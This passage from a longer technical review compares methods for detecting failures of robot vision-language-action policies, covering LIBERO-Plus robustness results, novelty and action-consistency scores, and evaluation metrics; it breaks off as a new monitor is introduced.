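Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took the simulated household tasks of LIBERO and changed them in seven ways:

- Light: the color, direction and shine of the lighting, and whether objects cast shadows.
- Background: the texture of the walls, floor or table.
- Camera: the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, circles the scene or tilts by 2 to 10 degrees.
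- Robot start: the arm begins with different joint angles.
- Layout: unfamiliar objects appear, or the target object lies somewhere else.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the wording.
- Sensor noise: blur and similar distortions affect the images.

The final benchmark has 10,030 changed scenes. The next table shows success rates for five vision-language-action models fine-tuned only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. Some had been pretrained on more varied robot data. Zhang and colleagues compiled the figures for OpenVLA and π0 in their paper on EqC. The figures for X-VLA and π0.5 come from *ΔWAM* (2026), and those for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026).

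| Policy | Original scenes | Light | Background | Camera | Robot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 23.4% | 89.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable. Fei and colleagues ran an initial study and then a final benchmark with a rebalanced set of scenes. The π0 row matches the initial study, while OpenVLA's results in changed scenes match the final benchmark. Which set of π0 results is used makes little difference here. Under changed light, π0 succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts in the initial study and 85.0 percent in the final benchmark.

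Whether a change is harmful depends on the policy. New lighting severely degrades OpenVLA's performance but has no measurable effect on π0.5. π0 almost always fails from new starting positions, while X-VLA handles them well and struggles most with camera changes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy with nearly the opposite profile to π0. It succeeded in 77.2 percent of scenes with a new camera angle but only 53.5 percent with new lighting. So there is no general ranking of changes from harmless to harmful for a monitor's designer to use.

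The effect of a changed scene also depends on the task. In a similar test with two-armed robots, also reported in *ΔWAM*, changed lighting cut π0.5's success rate from 78.4 to 49.6 percent.

### Why some changes do no harm

How well a policy copes with a changed scene depends partly on which images it relies on. OpenVLA uses only the outside camera, whereas several of the sturdier policies also have a camera on the wrist. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside image with a black frame, three such policies still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of attempts. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero. They also compared two versions of one policy in scenes with a new outside camera angle. The version with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7 percent of these scenes, and the version without one in 16.8 percent. A novelty score that gives both views equal weight may therefore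 react strongly to a change in the image that the policy needs less.

Adding unfamiliar objects to a scene lowered the success rates of several policies only slightly, but moving the target object lowered them a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that these policies have largely memorized where the target usually is. This is a problem for a monitor that looks for novelty in the image, because adding a large object can change more of the image than moving the target slightly.

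A change can also be harmless because the policy ignores the input that changed. Rewording the instructions reduced success surprisingly little, so Fei and colleagues gave one policy no instruction at all, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The policy had mostly been ignoring its instructions. Its movements in the failed attempts were those of a successful attempt at the original task, so a density score might well rate them as typical.

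Finally, changes that a policy tolerates one at a time can be harmful together. If two changes each reduce success to 80 percent of its former level and their effects are independent, both together would reduce it to 64 percent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one policy and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent.

### The same images after more training

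Training can make a harmful change nearly harmless. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful trajectories in varied scenes and used them to train a policy further. Its success rate with new camera angles rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with new starting positions it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar gain in scenes with new camera angles, from 58.1 to 95.4 percent, after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. These scenes are no longer novel to the policies, because the new training data cover such changes, but a monitor fitted before the extra training would still flag them.

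The objection does not apply to the EqC result. EqC changes how a policy produces an action chunk. The policy starts from random noise and adjusts the chunk step by step to increase a learned energy function. Zhang and colleagues trained π0 this way on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations only. Its success rate was 61.7 percent with new camera angles, compared with the 15.8 percent they list for the standard version, and 39.0 percent with new starting positions, compared with 6.6 percent.

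The gain is probably not due to EqC. The comparison in *ΔWAM* includes a rerun of π0 without EqC, which reached success rates of 61.0 percent on the camera scenes and 40.8 percent on the starting positions. Most of the gain may come from details of the training run. That would be, if anything, more troubling for monitoring, because two versions of the same policy could then differ by 45 percentage points on the same kind of scene.

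Results from a real robot arm are much more limited. In *ZimaBlue*, the arm had to put two pieces of bread on a plate or stack two bowls. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on the ordinary table, and in 12 of 20 when the table had a tablecloth and unfamiliar objects on it. In some failures the gripper caught the cloth, much as in the second invented kitchen. A version of the policy that reacted more slowly to new images succeeded in all 20 attempts on the ordinary table but only 8 of 20 on the changed one. With so few trials the exact numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that how quickly a policy reacts also affects how much a change harms its performance.

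### What a perfect novelty detector would achieve

As shown earlier, the precision of a perfect novelty detector equals the failure rate in novel scenes. The next table applies this to the light and camera changes, assuming that the robot meets original and changed scenes equally often.

| Policy and change | Failure rate in original scenes | Precision of the alarm | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
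|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, light | 23.5% | 91.9% | 80% | 0.85 |
| π0, light | 5.8% | 20.4% | 78% | 0.66 |
| π0.5, light | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| π0, camera | 5.8% | 84.2% | 94% | 0.90 |
| π0 with EqC, camera | 5.7% | 38.3% | 87% | 0.74 |
| π0.5, camera | 3.1% | 24.6% | 89% | 0.73 |

The detector raises the same alarms in the first three rows. These alarms are correct 92 percent of the time for OpenVLA, 20 percent for π0 and 3 percent for π0.5. For π0, four out of five alarms about the light are false, but an alarm about the camera deserves attention.

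Pooling the two kinds of change hides this difference. In *RoboSeed*, ABot-M0 failed in 58 of 1,142 scenes with changed light and in 549 of 1,599 with a changed camera. If the detector flagged all of these scenes, 22 percent of its alarms would be correct overall, but the share would be 5 percent for changed light and 34 percent for a changed camera.

The alarm is less precise for the stronger policies, but still useful. A detector of camera changes would catch 89 percent of π0.5's failures in this mix, because that policy so rarely fails in the original scenes. It would also raise about three false alarms for every correct one.

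A real novelty score could do better than this calculation suggests, because it can rise with the size of the change instead of treating all changed scenes alike. Fei and colleagues sorted their scenes into five levels of difficulty, and the policy in *Leap-VLA* succeeded in 80.4 percent of the easiest and 53.3 percent of the hardest. A score that rose with difficulty would put more of the failures above the threshold. But they set the levels by how often four reference policies succeeded, not by how unusual the scenes look, so the success rates don't show whether a novelty score would rise with difficulty.

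### Warning signs inside OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren looked for warning signs of failure in OpenVLA's internal activations. They ran the policy on five LIBERO tasks, with 20 attempts per task under each condition, and altered only the policy's input images. One alteration covered part of each image with a black rectangle. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with clean images and in 17 of 100 with the rectangle. A detector that flagged every attempt with the rectangle and no attempt with clean images would have caught 83 of the 126 failures across both conditions and raised 17 false alarms.

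Mahato and Ren used a probe instead of a density score. The probe is a simple linear classifier trained to recognize activations from the last steps before a failure, so training it requires recorded failures. On the attempts with the rectangle, it reached an AUROC of 0.972, where 1 is perfect.

The figure measures how well the probe separates the 15 steps leading up to each failure from the other steps in failed attempts, not how well it predicts whether an attempt will fail. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe could do well by tracking how far the attempt has progressed. They also used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed for fitting and testing, so they describe the result as separation in hindsight, not prediction. When they shifted the images sideways instead of covering them, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689.

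Few steps come just before a failure, so even a probe with a high AUROC can give many false warnings. This probe's precision, averaged over possible thresholds, was only about 0.35. In a separate check with clean images, it gave 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails with clean images too, but no operator could respond to three warnings in every attempt.

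Much of this comes from how Mahato and Ren set the threshold. They put it at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, so about 5 percent of clean steps exceed it by construction, and an attempt can last hundreds of steps. The warning rule requires two crossings in a row, which removes some of these crossings but not enough. Conformal methods avoid the problem by basing the threshold on the highest score in each rollout. The count of 3.32 comes from the same clean runs used to set the threshold, so the rate on new runs could be higher.

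Oddly, the policy had no failures in 100 attempts with altered colors, compared with 43 from the same starting positions with clean images. Chance alone could not plausibly explain such a gap. Mahato and Ren note that a condition without failures cannot test a detector, but they do not explain why the failures disappeared. The new colors may have happened to suit the policy, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

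### Forecasting success from novelty

The best case for novelty scores in this area comes from Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*. They wanted to know which changes would harm a policy before trying them on a robot. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary attempts and have an image generator edit them, for example by adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model discards unconvincing edits.
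2. Compute the policy's embedding of each edited image and its average distance to the nearest embeddings from ordinary attempts.
3. Set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35 percent in the experiments.
4. For each kind of change, count the share of edited images above the threshold, and forecast that the policy will fail at that rate.

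Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts for two grasping policies under twelve conditions, in more than 500 attempts on a real arm. The conditions included colored light, colored tabletops, a trash can, a laptop, a person close to the table and a table at a different height. The correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of the conditions was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The forecast success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first and 19 for the second. With about 20 attempts per policy in each condition, the measured success rates are uncertain by roughly 10 points, so an average error of 10 points is about as small as the experiment could show.

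Raising or lowering a table by a few centimeters, a change that looks minor, reduced success from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. The score correctly ranked the table change as more harmful, presumably because it used the policy's own embedding, which depends more on the table's height than on the person. This is evidence that density scores measure more than how different a picture looks.

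Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose where to collect more training data, adding about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for one policy. After further training, the policy's success rate was two to seven times as high in those conditions. It was also two to five times as high under other lighting and backgrounds, where they had collected no new demonstrations.

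The detector's accuracy depends on settings such as the number of neighbors, and the main results use some of the better settings. For the second policy, most settings gave a rank correlation between about 0.5 and 0.75, but one gave 0.17. When Majumdar and colleagues applied the detector to real images of the changed scenes, the usual threshold flagged most of them for this policy. They therefore loosened the threshold by assuming an ordinary success rate of 80 percent instead of 65, and the average error after that was 21 points. They call the remaining mismatch the "anomaly-to-failure gap" and point out that the method cannot detect invisible changes such as a heavier object.

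### From a condition to a single rollout

A novelty score can correctly forecast the failure rate in a condition even if it doesn't identify which attempts will fail. Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts in dim light. The score flags the first image in 40 of them, and the robot drops the mug in 40. The forecast is exactly right because the two totals match. It would be just as accurate if all the alarms came in attempts that failed, if all came in attempts that succeeded, or if they were unrelated to the outcomes, in which case about 16 would precede a failure.

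RoboART sets the threshold so that the two totals match in ordinary conditions, which would work equally well if the scores were random numbers. The score is tested in the other conditions, where the alarm rate should rise and fall with the failure rate. Majumdar and colleagues show that it does, but they compare twelve pairs of rates, not individual attempts.

The distinction is easy to lose when a test set mixes conditions. Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts in an easy kitchen, where it fails 10 times, and 100 in a hard kitchen, where it fails 90 times. The score flags 10 attempts in the easy kitchen and 90 in the hard one, but within each kitchen it chooses them at random. On average, the results are:

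| Kitchen | Failures flagged | Successes not flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 0.82 |

The combined balanced accuracy of 0.82 comes entirely from telling the kitchens apart. Raising an alarm on every attempt in the hard kitchen, and on no others, would score higher, at 0.90.

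Telling the kitchens apart helps the owner decide where to use the robot or which demonstrations to collect next, but it doesn't predict which attempts in the easy kitchen will be the ten that fail. To show that a score can predict those failures, researchers have to compare failed and successful attempts under the same condition. They also need images from later in the attempt, because an image taken before the arm moves cannot show a grasp that is about to slip.

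## Detector comparisons on rollouts sorted by novelty and outcome

Römer and colleagues made this kind of comparison to test FIPER, a monitor that combines a novelty score with a measure of how scattered the policy's proposed movements are. They sorted attempts by outcome and by whether the researchers had changed the scene. This gives the same four cases as the mug example, so one can check directly whether a score is higher in familiar failures than in novel successes. Other groups have since tested similar scores on more tasks and much larger policies.

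### The FIPER experiment

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. They fitted the novelty score and set the thresholds using only successful attempts.

| Task | What changed | Successes for calibration | Test rollouts, unchanged / changed | Success rate, unchanged / changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | Block dimensions, box positions | 50 | 100 / 300 | 89% / 57% |
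| Block stacking | Block sizes, target location | 50 | 200 / 600 | 60% / 36% |
| T-block | Size and proportions of the block | 50 | 150 / 150 | 40% / 29% |
| Rope (real) | Rope's starting position and rotation | 10 | 0 / 20 | – / 50% |
| Chair (real) | Chair's starting position | 10 | 0 / 20 | – / 67% |

FIPER's novelty score is random network distillation applied to the policy's embeddings. Its other signal is action entropy. On each pass, the policy generates between 30 and 256 alternative action chunks instead of one. The monitor divides space into small cells and counts how many of the predicted gripper positions fall into each. If a share p_c falls into cell c, the entropy for that movement is

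−Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the monitor adds this up over the movements in the chunk. Suppose 16 of 32 predictions bring the mug robot's hand to the left of the handle and 16 to the right, with each group inside one cell. The entropy is 1 bit, even though the two groups lie far apart. If the 32 predictions spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance for this reason: a policy that has learned two good ways to do a task should not trigger an alarm.

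In the FIPER paper, scores were expected to be lowest in familiar successes, followed by novel successes, familiar failures and novel failures. The most important gap is the one between novel successes and familiar failures. In the three simulated tasks, both of FIPER's signals averaged clearly higher in familiar failures than in novel successes. This gap was wider for FIPER's novelty score than for two other embedding scores: PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of past embeddings, and logpZO, the flow-based score from Xu and colleagues.

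This is evidence that an embedding score can respond more to failure than to a changed scene. But the scores are averaged over individual moments, presumably including some after something has visibly gone wrong, and one high score is enough to cause a false alarm even when the average is low. The labels also apply to the whole scenario rather than to each observation, so a robot that has drifted somewhere no demonstration went still counts as "familiar" if nobody changed the scene. High scores in familiar failures are therefore expected from compounding errors, and they don't show that the score measures anything other than novelty.

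### From scores to alarms

The next table shows the balanced accuracy of the alarms. For comparison, the second column gives the figure for a perfect detector of changed scenes, calculated earlier for the simulated tasks.

| Task | Perfect scene-change detector | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | FIPER's novelty score | Action entropy | FIPER (both signals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
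| Block stacking | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T-block | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rope | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In the simulated tasks, the only ones with both unchanged and changed scenes, the three embedding scores averaged between 0.61 and 0.64, and the perfect scene-change detector averaged 0.59. So the embedding scores predicted failure only slightly better than a label for whether someone had altered the scene.

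Block stacking is an exception. PCA-kmeans caught practically all of the 464 failures, including the 80 or so in unchanged scenes, and raised no alarm in 51 percent of the successes, or about 171. Only 120 successes were in unchanged scenes, so at least 51 of the successes without an alarm must have been in changed scenes. Its alarms came on average after 19 percent of the time limit, so most were not simply triggered by attempts running too long. A simple distance to past embeddings can thus separate failure from harmless novelty, at least in this task.

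The T-block results are much less encouraging. FIPER's novelty score raised false alarms in 69 percent of the roughly 103 successes. Even if the other 31 percent were all in unchanged scenes, it must have raised false alarms in at least 28 of the 60 successes there, or 47 percent. Römer and colleagues had set the tolerable rate between 1 and 10 percent and used a type of threshold that should keep false alarms within that rate. The excess is probably because they reused the fitting rollouts for calibration. The score is unusually low on those rollouts, which makes the threshold too low for new ones. They suggest that using separate rollouts for fitting and calibration might reduce the excess.

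The choice of settings also affects the comparison. For each method, Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 passes and three types of threshold, and kept the combination with the highest time-weighted accuracy across the five test tasks. All the figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, and FIPER had an additional window length to choose. Time-weighted accuracy rewards early alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm on the first pass of every rollout scores 0.50, and PCA-kmeans did the same in the chair task. FIPER averaged 0.65. The emphasis on early alarms may also partly explain why PCA-kmeans avoided false alarms in only 24 percent of successful rollouts on average, since a stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

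### Requiring both signals

FIPER raises an alarm only when the novelty score and the action entropy are above their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with an alarm on either signal alone, using three types of threshold. The conformal guarantee applies to a constant threshold and to a "band" that follows the average score over time, but not to a simpler threshold set separately for each step of the attempt.

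| Rule | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Per-step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Both signals | Band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both signals | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Either signal | Per-step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Either signal | Band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either signal | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

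With per-step thresholds, requiring both signals catches 91 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 35 percent of successes. Accepting either signal catches every failure but also flags 95 percent of successes. This comparison is unfair to the "either" rule, which needs stricter thresholds to work. Its best result, with a constant threshold, is 0.68, 10 points below the best result for requiring both.

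FIPER's main results use the per-step threshold. Like the threshold Mahato and Ren used, it gives a successful rollout a new chance of a false alarm on every pass. The band gives the same balanced accuracy and keeps the guarantee for familiar successes, but its alarms come after 47 percent of the time limit instead of 30. Römer and colleagues consider the band better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them. With thresholds that depend on the time step, a harmless delay may also look abnormal. If the mug robot misses the handle and grasps it on a second attempt, everything afterwards happens later than in the calibration rollouts.

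Adding the novelty condition to action entropy raises average balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78. The gain is 16 points in the chair task, 3 in the rope task, 1 in block sorting, and 0 in block stacking and the T-block task. Most of the improvement therefore comes from 20 attempts to push a chair, of which about 13 succeeded. In the simulated tasks, the novelty condition raised the true negative rate by 1 to 3 points. It may well be useful on real robots, but there is little evidence for this.

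Römer and colleagues conclude that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. The true positive rate of 91 percent supports this only weakly, because the thresholds behind it are so low that nearly every successful rollout exceeds at least one.

### FAIL-Detect in familiar and changed conditions

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in their study of FAIL-Detect, and they report true positive and true negative rates separately for familiar and changed conditions. In simulation, they raised the outside camera by 10 centimeters partway through the attempt, as if somebody had bumped it. One of their policies still succeeded in most attempts at each of three tasks. Its success rate fell from 85 to 63 percent when passing a hammer between two arms, from 98 to 84 percent when placing a can in a bin, and from 77 to 53 percent when assembling a frame and hanging a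 tool on it.

The scenario label counts every failure in an unchanged scene as familiar, so these scenes test whether a density score can catch familiar failures. When the policy had to put a square on a peg under unchanged conditions, logpZO and random network distillation separated failures from successes fairly well, but PCA-kmeans missed most failures. In one example, logpZO rose sharply when the square slipped out of the gripper, and in another it rose when the robot dropped the hammer. As with the broken mug, both alarms came too late to prevent the failure.

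Xu and colleagues also observed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. This probably helps them detect missed grasps, but not a wrong choice of object.

The best score for each task averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. A user would do somewhat worse, because nobody knows in advance which score will be best for a new task. In the simulated comparisons, logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 cases and random network distillation in 10, but PCA-kmeans in only 3.

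The towel experiments are the clearest test of harmless novelty. A robot folding a towel that started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it, succeeded in 58 percent of 50 attempts. When another robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or gray one, one policy succeeded in 76 percent of attempts and another in 52 percent. With thresholds set on successes from the original scenes, most of the scores did worse. The true negative rate was sometimes close to zero, meaning that almost every success in the changed scene set off an alarm. The same kind of threshold had worked well for the bumped camera. Xu and colleagues suggest that their real policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated ones, which fits the slow, jerky successes mentioned earlier.

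To fix this, they set a new threshold using successes from the changed scene, which improved the results. This required 17 successes with the crumpled towel and 20 with the green one. At a success rate of 58 percent, collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts, of which about 12 fail. The owner would therefore have about a dozen recorded failures, and the main advantage of a success-only monitor would largely disappear. The crumpled towel would also no longer be novel to the monitor.

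### Feature distance and action consistency in two VLAs

Seligmann and colleagues tested a novelty score on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. The score, one of two signals in their monitor VLA-FAIL, is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features from those in the training data. The other signal is action consistency, which measures how well successive predictions agree. In most of the real tasks, π0.5 predicts a chunk of 20 movements and the robot executes 10 before the next prediction, so the last 10 movements of the old chunk cover the same period as the first 10 of the new one. If the old chunk moves the mug robot's hand left and the new one moves it right, the two disagree. The monitor divides the disagreement by the speed of the movement, since a centimeter matters more in slow, precise work, and then smooths it over time so that a single change of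 plan does not cause an alarm.

The tests covered six tasks on a real arm and about 9,600 simulated attempts from LIBERO-Plus. Each real attempt ran until the time limit even if the robot had already finished, so a monitor could not detect failures from their length. The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. An uninformative score would have an area about equal to the failure rate. The figures for the real tasks are averages of the published per-task results.

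| Policy and tests | Failure rate | Feature distance | Action consistency | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, real | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Feature distance is clearly informative, but action consistency does better in every row, and it also slightly outperforms the combination. Seligmann and colleagues prefer the combination because it does reasonably well on nearly all tasks, whereas each signal alone does poorly on some. Feature distance also tends to react earlier. For X-VLA in LIBERO-Plus, the combination gave earlier alarms than action consistency at comparable precision, but for π0.5 it did not.

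These results pool familiar and changed scenes. Seligmann and colleagues report that, on the real robot, most policies failed in the changed setups and did much better in familiar ones. Novelty and failure therefore mostly occurred together in those tests, so some of the feature distance's success may come from detecting a changed scene.

How well feature distance worked also depended heavily on the policy. With conformal thresholds in LIBERO-Plus, it caught 20 to 44 percent of π0.5's failures, depending on the group of tasks, while action consistency caught 58 to 93 percent. For X-VLA, feature distance reportedly caught every failure in all four groups, with a precision of 87 to 98 percent. In two of the groups, this is better than seems possible given the published areas under the precision-recall curve, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

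When either signal could trigger an alarm, VLA-FAIL caught 78 to 94 percent of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in roughly 7 to 14 percent of successes, compared with 35 percent for FIPER. The difference is probably due mainly to the calibration data. Seligmann and colleagues drew their calibration successes at random from the test rollouts, so the thresholds already allowed for the kinds of harmless novelty that appeared in testing. Thresholds set in one kitchen don't have this advantage when the robot is moved to another.

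Seligmann and colleagues also tried random network distillation and logpZO on the same features, and both gave almost the same averages as Mahalanobis distance. The choice of features mattered much more. Both VLAs start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action, so their last-layer features vary with the noise even when the scene stays the same. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by always computing the features from the same noise. When they let the noise vary, the area under the precision-recall curve for random network distillation with π0.5 dropped from 0.73 to 0.49.

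The two signals tended to catch different failures. Action consistency did well when the robot moved rapidly and jerkily. Feature distance did better when the policy repeated an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the situation. The result for repeated actions is somewhat better than the theory might suggest, since repeated attempts could look like ordinary ones. But VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both features and actions remain consistent. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction.

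### Why VLA-FAIL accepts either signal

The idea of assigning different detectors to different failures goes back at least to *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), and Agia's later dissertation includes it. The paper divides failures into erratic and stalled ones. In erratic failures, the robot's planned movements keep changing, and it may knock something over. In stalled failures, which the paper calls task progression failures, the movements are consistent but do not accomplish the task. For instance, the robot stands still or puts an object in the wrong place.

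Their monitor, Sentinel, has a detector for each group. One, STAC, samples many action chunks on each pass, measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous pass, and adds up the changes over the attempt. The other is a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues considered acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. It detected more than 97 percent of failures, 18 percent more than either detector detected alone. Neither detector uses a feature-density score.

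Later tests revealed problems with STAC. In the peg task, Xu and colleagues found that its alarms came after 352 steps on average, although a successful attempt took only 151. Because STAC adds up changes over the whole attempt, a failed attempt can exceed the threshold just by lasting longer. Römer and colleagues found that STAC caught only 9 percent of failures in block sorting. They attribute this to the task having several good solutions, so the planned movements also change abruptly in successful attempts when the policy commits to one.

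VLA-FAIL, like Sentinel, raises an alarm when either signal fires, while FIPER requires both. The rules rest on different assumptions about whether failures trigger both signals. Suppose the mug robot fails 100 times. If 40 failures show up only in the features, 40 only in the actions and 20 in both, requiring both signals catches 20 and accepting either catches 100. If all 100 show up in both, requiring both still catches them all and avoids false alarms triggered by only one signal. Seligmann and colleagues observed failures that triggered only one of their signals, which is a good reason to accept either.

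The rules also work best with different thresholds. If each signal has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a familiar success, requiring both signals to raise an alarm keeps the limit at 5 percent, while accepting an alarm from either raises it to 10 percent. FIPER requires both, so it uses low thresholds and uses the second signal to remove false alarms, whereas VLA-FAIL accepts either and uses high thresholds, with the second signal catching failures the first misses. The studies do not show which approach is better, because they use different action signals, policies and calibration data.

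### Detectors trained on failures

*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on the last-layer features of both successful and failed rollouts. It argues that a monitor should not treat everything unfamiliar as a failure, because a general-purpose robot will constantly meet new tasks. The experiments hold some tasks out of training (3 of 10 in LIBERO) to test whether the detector also works on new ones.

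The next table compares the AUROC of one version of SAFE with that of logpZO. The last row before the average uses a reproduction of π0 in a different simulator, SimplerEnv.

| Policy | SAFE, familiar tasks | logpZO, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | logpZO, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| π0-FAST | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| π0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
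| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

On familiar tasks, the trained detector is hardly better than logpZO except with OpenVLA. On new tasks its average lead grows to 6 points, but most of that also comes from OpenVLA. So training on recorded failures seems to help most where logpZO works poorly. As with the easy and hard kitchens, some of a score's AUROC can come from differences in difficulty between tasks, so these figures may overstate how well either method predicts the outcome of a particular attempt.

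*SAFE* also plots the features of π0-FAST and finds that failures from different tasks gather in the same region. In one example, the features looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, and only then moved into this "failure zone". For that rollout, the trained detector therefore has the same timing problem as a density score.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested EqC as a detector only under familiar conditions, with 25 successes and 25 failures in ordinary block stacking. EqC reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.843 for Diff-DAgger, which measures how poorly a policy's predicted actions fit its training objective. With 50 rollouts, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the difference is suggestive at best. The test does show that a monitor can detect many failures when the scene has not changed. But it did not include a feature-density score, so it cannot show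 whether EqC detects failures that such a score would miss.

### Agreement between the studies and differences in measurement

Across the studies, embedding scores detected a substantial share of failures, including some in unchanged scenes, but novelty alone was not enough to indicate failure. Where researchers compared an embedding score with a good action-based signal for the same policy, the action-based signal often did as well or better, though this varied by task.

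The policy seems to matter as much as the detector. In the *SAFE* experiments, logpZO had an AUROC of 0.92 on familiar tasks with π0-FAST and 0.62 with OpenVLA, on the same benchmark. STAC varied even more, with an AUROC of 0.83 for π0-FAST and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for π0. In the LIBERO-Plus tests by Seligmann and colleagues, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve was close to 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. A detector that worked well with one policy therefore needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it with another.

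The published results cannot be combined into a single ranking because the groups measured different things. For example, the score of a useless monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout would depend on the measure used.

| Measure | Used by | Score of the useless monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Römer and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | Römer and colleagues | 0.50 |
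| Weighted accuracy | Xu and colleagues | The success rate; 0.98 in the unchanged can task |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Seligmann and colleagues | The failure rate; 0.10 to 0.79 |
| AUROC | *SAFE*; Zhang, Lei and colleagues | 0.50 |

Weighted accuracy is especially easy to misread because Xu and colleagues multiply the true positive rate by the share of successes and the true negative rate by the share of failures. When failures are rare, the measure depends almost entirely on catching them and barely penalizes false alarms. This may suit a robot whose failures are dangerous, but it lets a detector score well even if it often raises false alarms on harmless novelty.

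The studies also differ in their calibration data. Römer and colleagues set thresholds with 10 or 50 successful rollouts per task, Xu and colleagues tried both familiar and changed scenes, and Seligmann and colleagues used the same mixture as in the test. *SAFE* calibrates on tasks that the detector has already seen. The difference between a false-alarm rate of 10 percent in one of these studies and 35 percent in another may reflect the choice of calibration rollouts more than the quality of the score.

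## False alarms in use: labelled harmless anomalies and trials with human takeover

The detector comparisons sorted scenes into changed and unchanged, so they could not show what had set off a particular false alarm. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) measured this more directly in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* by labeling individual camera frames. They marked harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background or stray screws on the work surface, separately from failures, such as a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron.

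### Harmless anomalies with their own label

The labels cover two sets of recordings. BotFails contains ten household and industrial tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws, in which a person steered the robot arm. The other set shows a learned policy soldering. Its failures are the policy's own, but it contains fewer kinds of anomaly. Rolland and colleagues used both sets to test FIDeL, a monitor with three stages:

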